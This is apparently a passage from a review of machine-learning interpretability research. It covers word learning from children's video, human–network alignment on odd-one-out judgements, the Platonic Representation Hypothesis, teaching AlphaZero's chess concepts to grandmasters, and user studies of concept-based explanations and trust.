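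The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames, only one of which showed a ball. It chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, scored only slightly higher, at 66.7%. Some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in this test.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with all three children, using automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Vong and Lake suspect the third child's network did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things the child was not looking at. More data helped only a little. Training on about 3.5 times as much data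 from the first child as in 2024 gave an accuracy of 63.2% on the original 22 categories.

The test frames came from the same children's homes, so a network could have learned to recognise only the particular balls in one house when it learned "ball". Training on a separate set of the first child's videos gave almost the same accuracy as training on the original set (57.1% and 56.9%), so the network probably had not memorised frames, but it may still have memorised objects. The 2024 network did only modestly well on 64 categories in unfamiliar pictures.

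Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake had studied the visual part separately in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), reporting that networks of a generic design could learn broadly useful visual representations from each child's video. But those networks went through the recordings many times in shuffled order, which no child can do. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Jiang, Yang and colleagues trained a network in a single chronological pass, with a memory that replayed some earlier moments, and the network still learned to link words to things. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses a larger collection of more than 800 hours from 31 children, and treats the generality of such learning as an open question.

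### Which picture is the odd one out?

Psychologists study how people relate concepts such as dogs, frogs and fish by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can apply the same test to a network by finding the two pictures with the most similar representations and counting the third as the odd one out. This gives information about how the network relates dogs to frogs or fish, which checking whether it chooses the right picture for "dog" does not.

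In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects with 20 million choices by VGG-16, a network trained on labelled photographs. They summarised each set of choices with a short list of dimensions, and each object has a weight of zero or more on every dimension. To compare two objects, their weights on each dimension are multiplied and the products are added. The pair with the largest total belongs together.

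A person and a network can have the same concepts but give them different importance. A made-up example has two dimensions, "animal" and "green". A person might give a frog the weights (1, 0.5), a dog (1, 0) and a lettuce (0, 0.5). The frog and the dog then score 1 as a pair, and the frog and the lettuce 0.25, so the lettuce is the odd one out. A network might give the frog (0.5, 1), the dog (0.5, 0) and the lettuce (0, 1). This reverses the two scores, so the dog is the odd one out.

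Mahner and colleagues found a difference of this kind between people and a network. The human choices required 68 dimensions, and raters judged most of these to be about meaning, such as whether an object is food. The network's choices required 70, and more of these were about appearance or mixed appearance with meaning. Similarities between objects in the human data had a correlation of 0.55 with those in the network's data.

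Individual concepts matched less well than their names suggested. The best-matched dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the others progressively less. One network dimension seemed to stand for animals, but it was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. The usual methods of interpretation had mostly failed to reveal such mismatches. For example, when the researchers generated pictures to maximise a dimension, the pictures generally fitted the labels people had given it. The researchers found the mismatches only when they compared human and network weights for the same objects.

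*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reported that larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, did not consistently match human judgements better, but that training on more varied data or captions did improve the match. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, but those related to sport or royalty were not.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately. Some trials used three very different kinds of thing, some used three examples of one category, and others used two examples of one category and one of another. They scored each network against the majority human answer, before and after training it further on human-like judgements. Guessing would match the majority answer 33% of the time.

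| Pictures in the trial | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| three different kinds of thing | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| three of the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two of one category, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the networks often identified the boundaries of a category correctly but were poor at relating broad categories to each other. One represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, probably because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. DINOv2, which had learned without labels, scored highest on the broad trials, at 57%.

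The extra judgements came from another network, which Muttenthaler and colleagues had first adjusted to match human choices. After retraining on these judgements, the networks placed lizards close to other animals. They also got better at classifying photographs from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, so the human relations were useful for more than imitating people. These scores show that networks can adopt human relations when taught them, but they aren't evidence that networks discover those relations on their own.

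### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they were trained on. Natural latents are one possible explanation for this. If the hypothesis is correct, a video network should represent the world much as a language model does, which would make its variables easier to name.

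Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in an image network's representation and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model's representation. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. In a small collection, both networks may match a car to the same other car simply because there are few to choose from. In a large one, the image network might match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption to one about the same make of car.

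Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million samples. The average overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of image networks or language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of samples instead of the nearest ten. They found the same pattern for text and video in a test with VideoMAE-v2 and 100,000 clips. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

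Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned how similarity between networks is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they showed that some similarity scores increase with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more layers from which to pick the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 24-layer networks have 576. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled captions could reach. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They propose that networks converge only on which things are close to each other.

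In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the important difference at any scale is between relations and distances. They connected all the samples in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that larger models increasingly shared the same links. The trend was weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths.

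Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of all these conclusions. A minimum spanning tree links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and they found that such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the test of close neighbours. They also found that the correction for shuffled captions can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. Some of the trend remained when they used one fixed layer per network. Whether the whole representation converges is therefore still an open question.

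Similarity scores, like probe results, also need a comparison with untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reported that language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity between networks may therefore come from their design.

Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not establish what the networks represent, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. If most photographs of cows show grass, two networks could agree about every neighbour of every cow while both respond to "cow or pasture". The retests give some support to naming a video network's variables with words borrowed from a language model when the categories are broad, such as "car", but much less when they are finer.

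### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People might also learn a machine's concepts instead of looking for human concepts in the machine. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Its input is a symbolic board on which every piece is already identified, so it does not have to find objects in raw sensor data. The experiments concern higher-level concepts, such as plans.

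In 2022, Tom McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They recovered many of them, although the program had never learned from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find concepts that chess players did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's representation. To find the direction behind a plan, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred (z⁺) with lines it rejected (z⁻), and looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

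v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step of every pair. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries of v at zero, which removes irrelevant information.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI agent that lacked it could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves. It was new if it contained information present in the representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human games.

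Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the final test. They first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally solved new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

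This is encouraging, since the players learned without receiving a name or definition for any concept. But with four players and no comparison group, the study cannot distinguish learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to this kind of puzzle. The results also don't show that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves, because the players saw only the moves and could have found their own reasons for them. Testing whether AlphaZero uses v would require changing the network along v.

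A concept that people can learn only from examples is awkward to discuss. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. In two small demonstrations, they taught a language model one word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. Both words stood for things people already understood, so the demonstrations did not test the harder task of teaching machine concepts to people.

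### What users gain from seeing concepts

Most systems that explain their outputs use familiar words. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people make better decisions, using two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

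Some participants worked alone, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "striped chest". A final group could change those concepts and watch the answer update. The shares of correct judgements were:

| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| no model | 76% | 73% |
| answer only | 81% | 79% |
| answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
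| answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw concepts along with the model's answer were only two to four percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the answer, and these differences were not statistically significant. They were also only slightly more accurate than the model by itself, which was right 80% of the time. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong about an email. On those emails, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

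About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. The participants who used the controls may just have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Their argument is only partly convincing, since diligence may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

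The conditions favoured the concepts. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. They also trained the second stage of the model on true concept values, so it could not learn to exploit leakage and the concepts determined its answer.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies with less encouraging results. In one, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Seeing the model's concepts made the blackjack players more accurate, but changing those concepts brought no significant further gain in either study.

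One reason may be that the models weighed the concepts differently from people. Only 14 of the dermatologists' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Corrections improved the answers in the original tests of concept bottlenecks by Koh and colleagues, but those corrections came from the dataset's true labels instead of from users.

The number of concepts matters too. Furby and colleagues cite research in which participants preferred to see no more than 32. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations made users slower and less satisfied. The bird model of Koh and colleagues had 112 concepts, so a designer may have to choose between a complete vocabulary and one that people will read. Layout could make a difference, however, since the 192 named values of an Ice Slider game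 would be tiresome to read as a list but are easy to take in as a picture of the board.

### Trust and prediction

An explanation can make people trust a system more than it deserves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. When the model was wrong, they did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. High user ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good.

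The dermatologists may have shown some of this excess trust. When they left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 82% of cases, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When they changed a concept, they agreed with the first diagnosis in 66% of cases. Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helped the doctors judge how far to trust the model. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the model.

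In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, participants who used the controls were less likely than those who saw only the answer to think the system could outperform a novice. The researchers suggest that seeing mistakes in the concepts may have reduced trust. Lower trust could be a benefit, since the model was wrong about one item in five.

A more direct test of understanding is to ask people what the system will do next. Bogani and colleagues cite several studies in which concepts helped participants predict a model's output, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which concepts did worse than other kinds of explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems to its users. The answers are easier to collect than predictions, but users can feel sure of what a system will do and still be wrong.

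Correct predictions would not prove that an explanation is true. If the cart-pole controller responded to the pole's shadow on the wall, a user who thought it responded to the pole would still predict every push. She would discover her mistake only if someone moved the lamp, which would shift the shadow without moving the pole.
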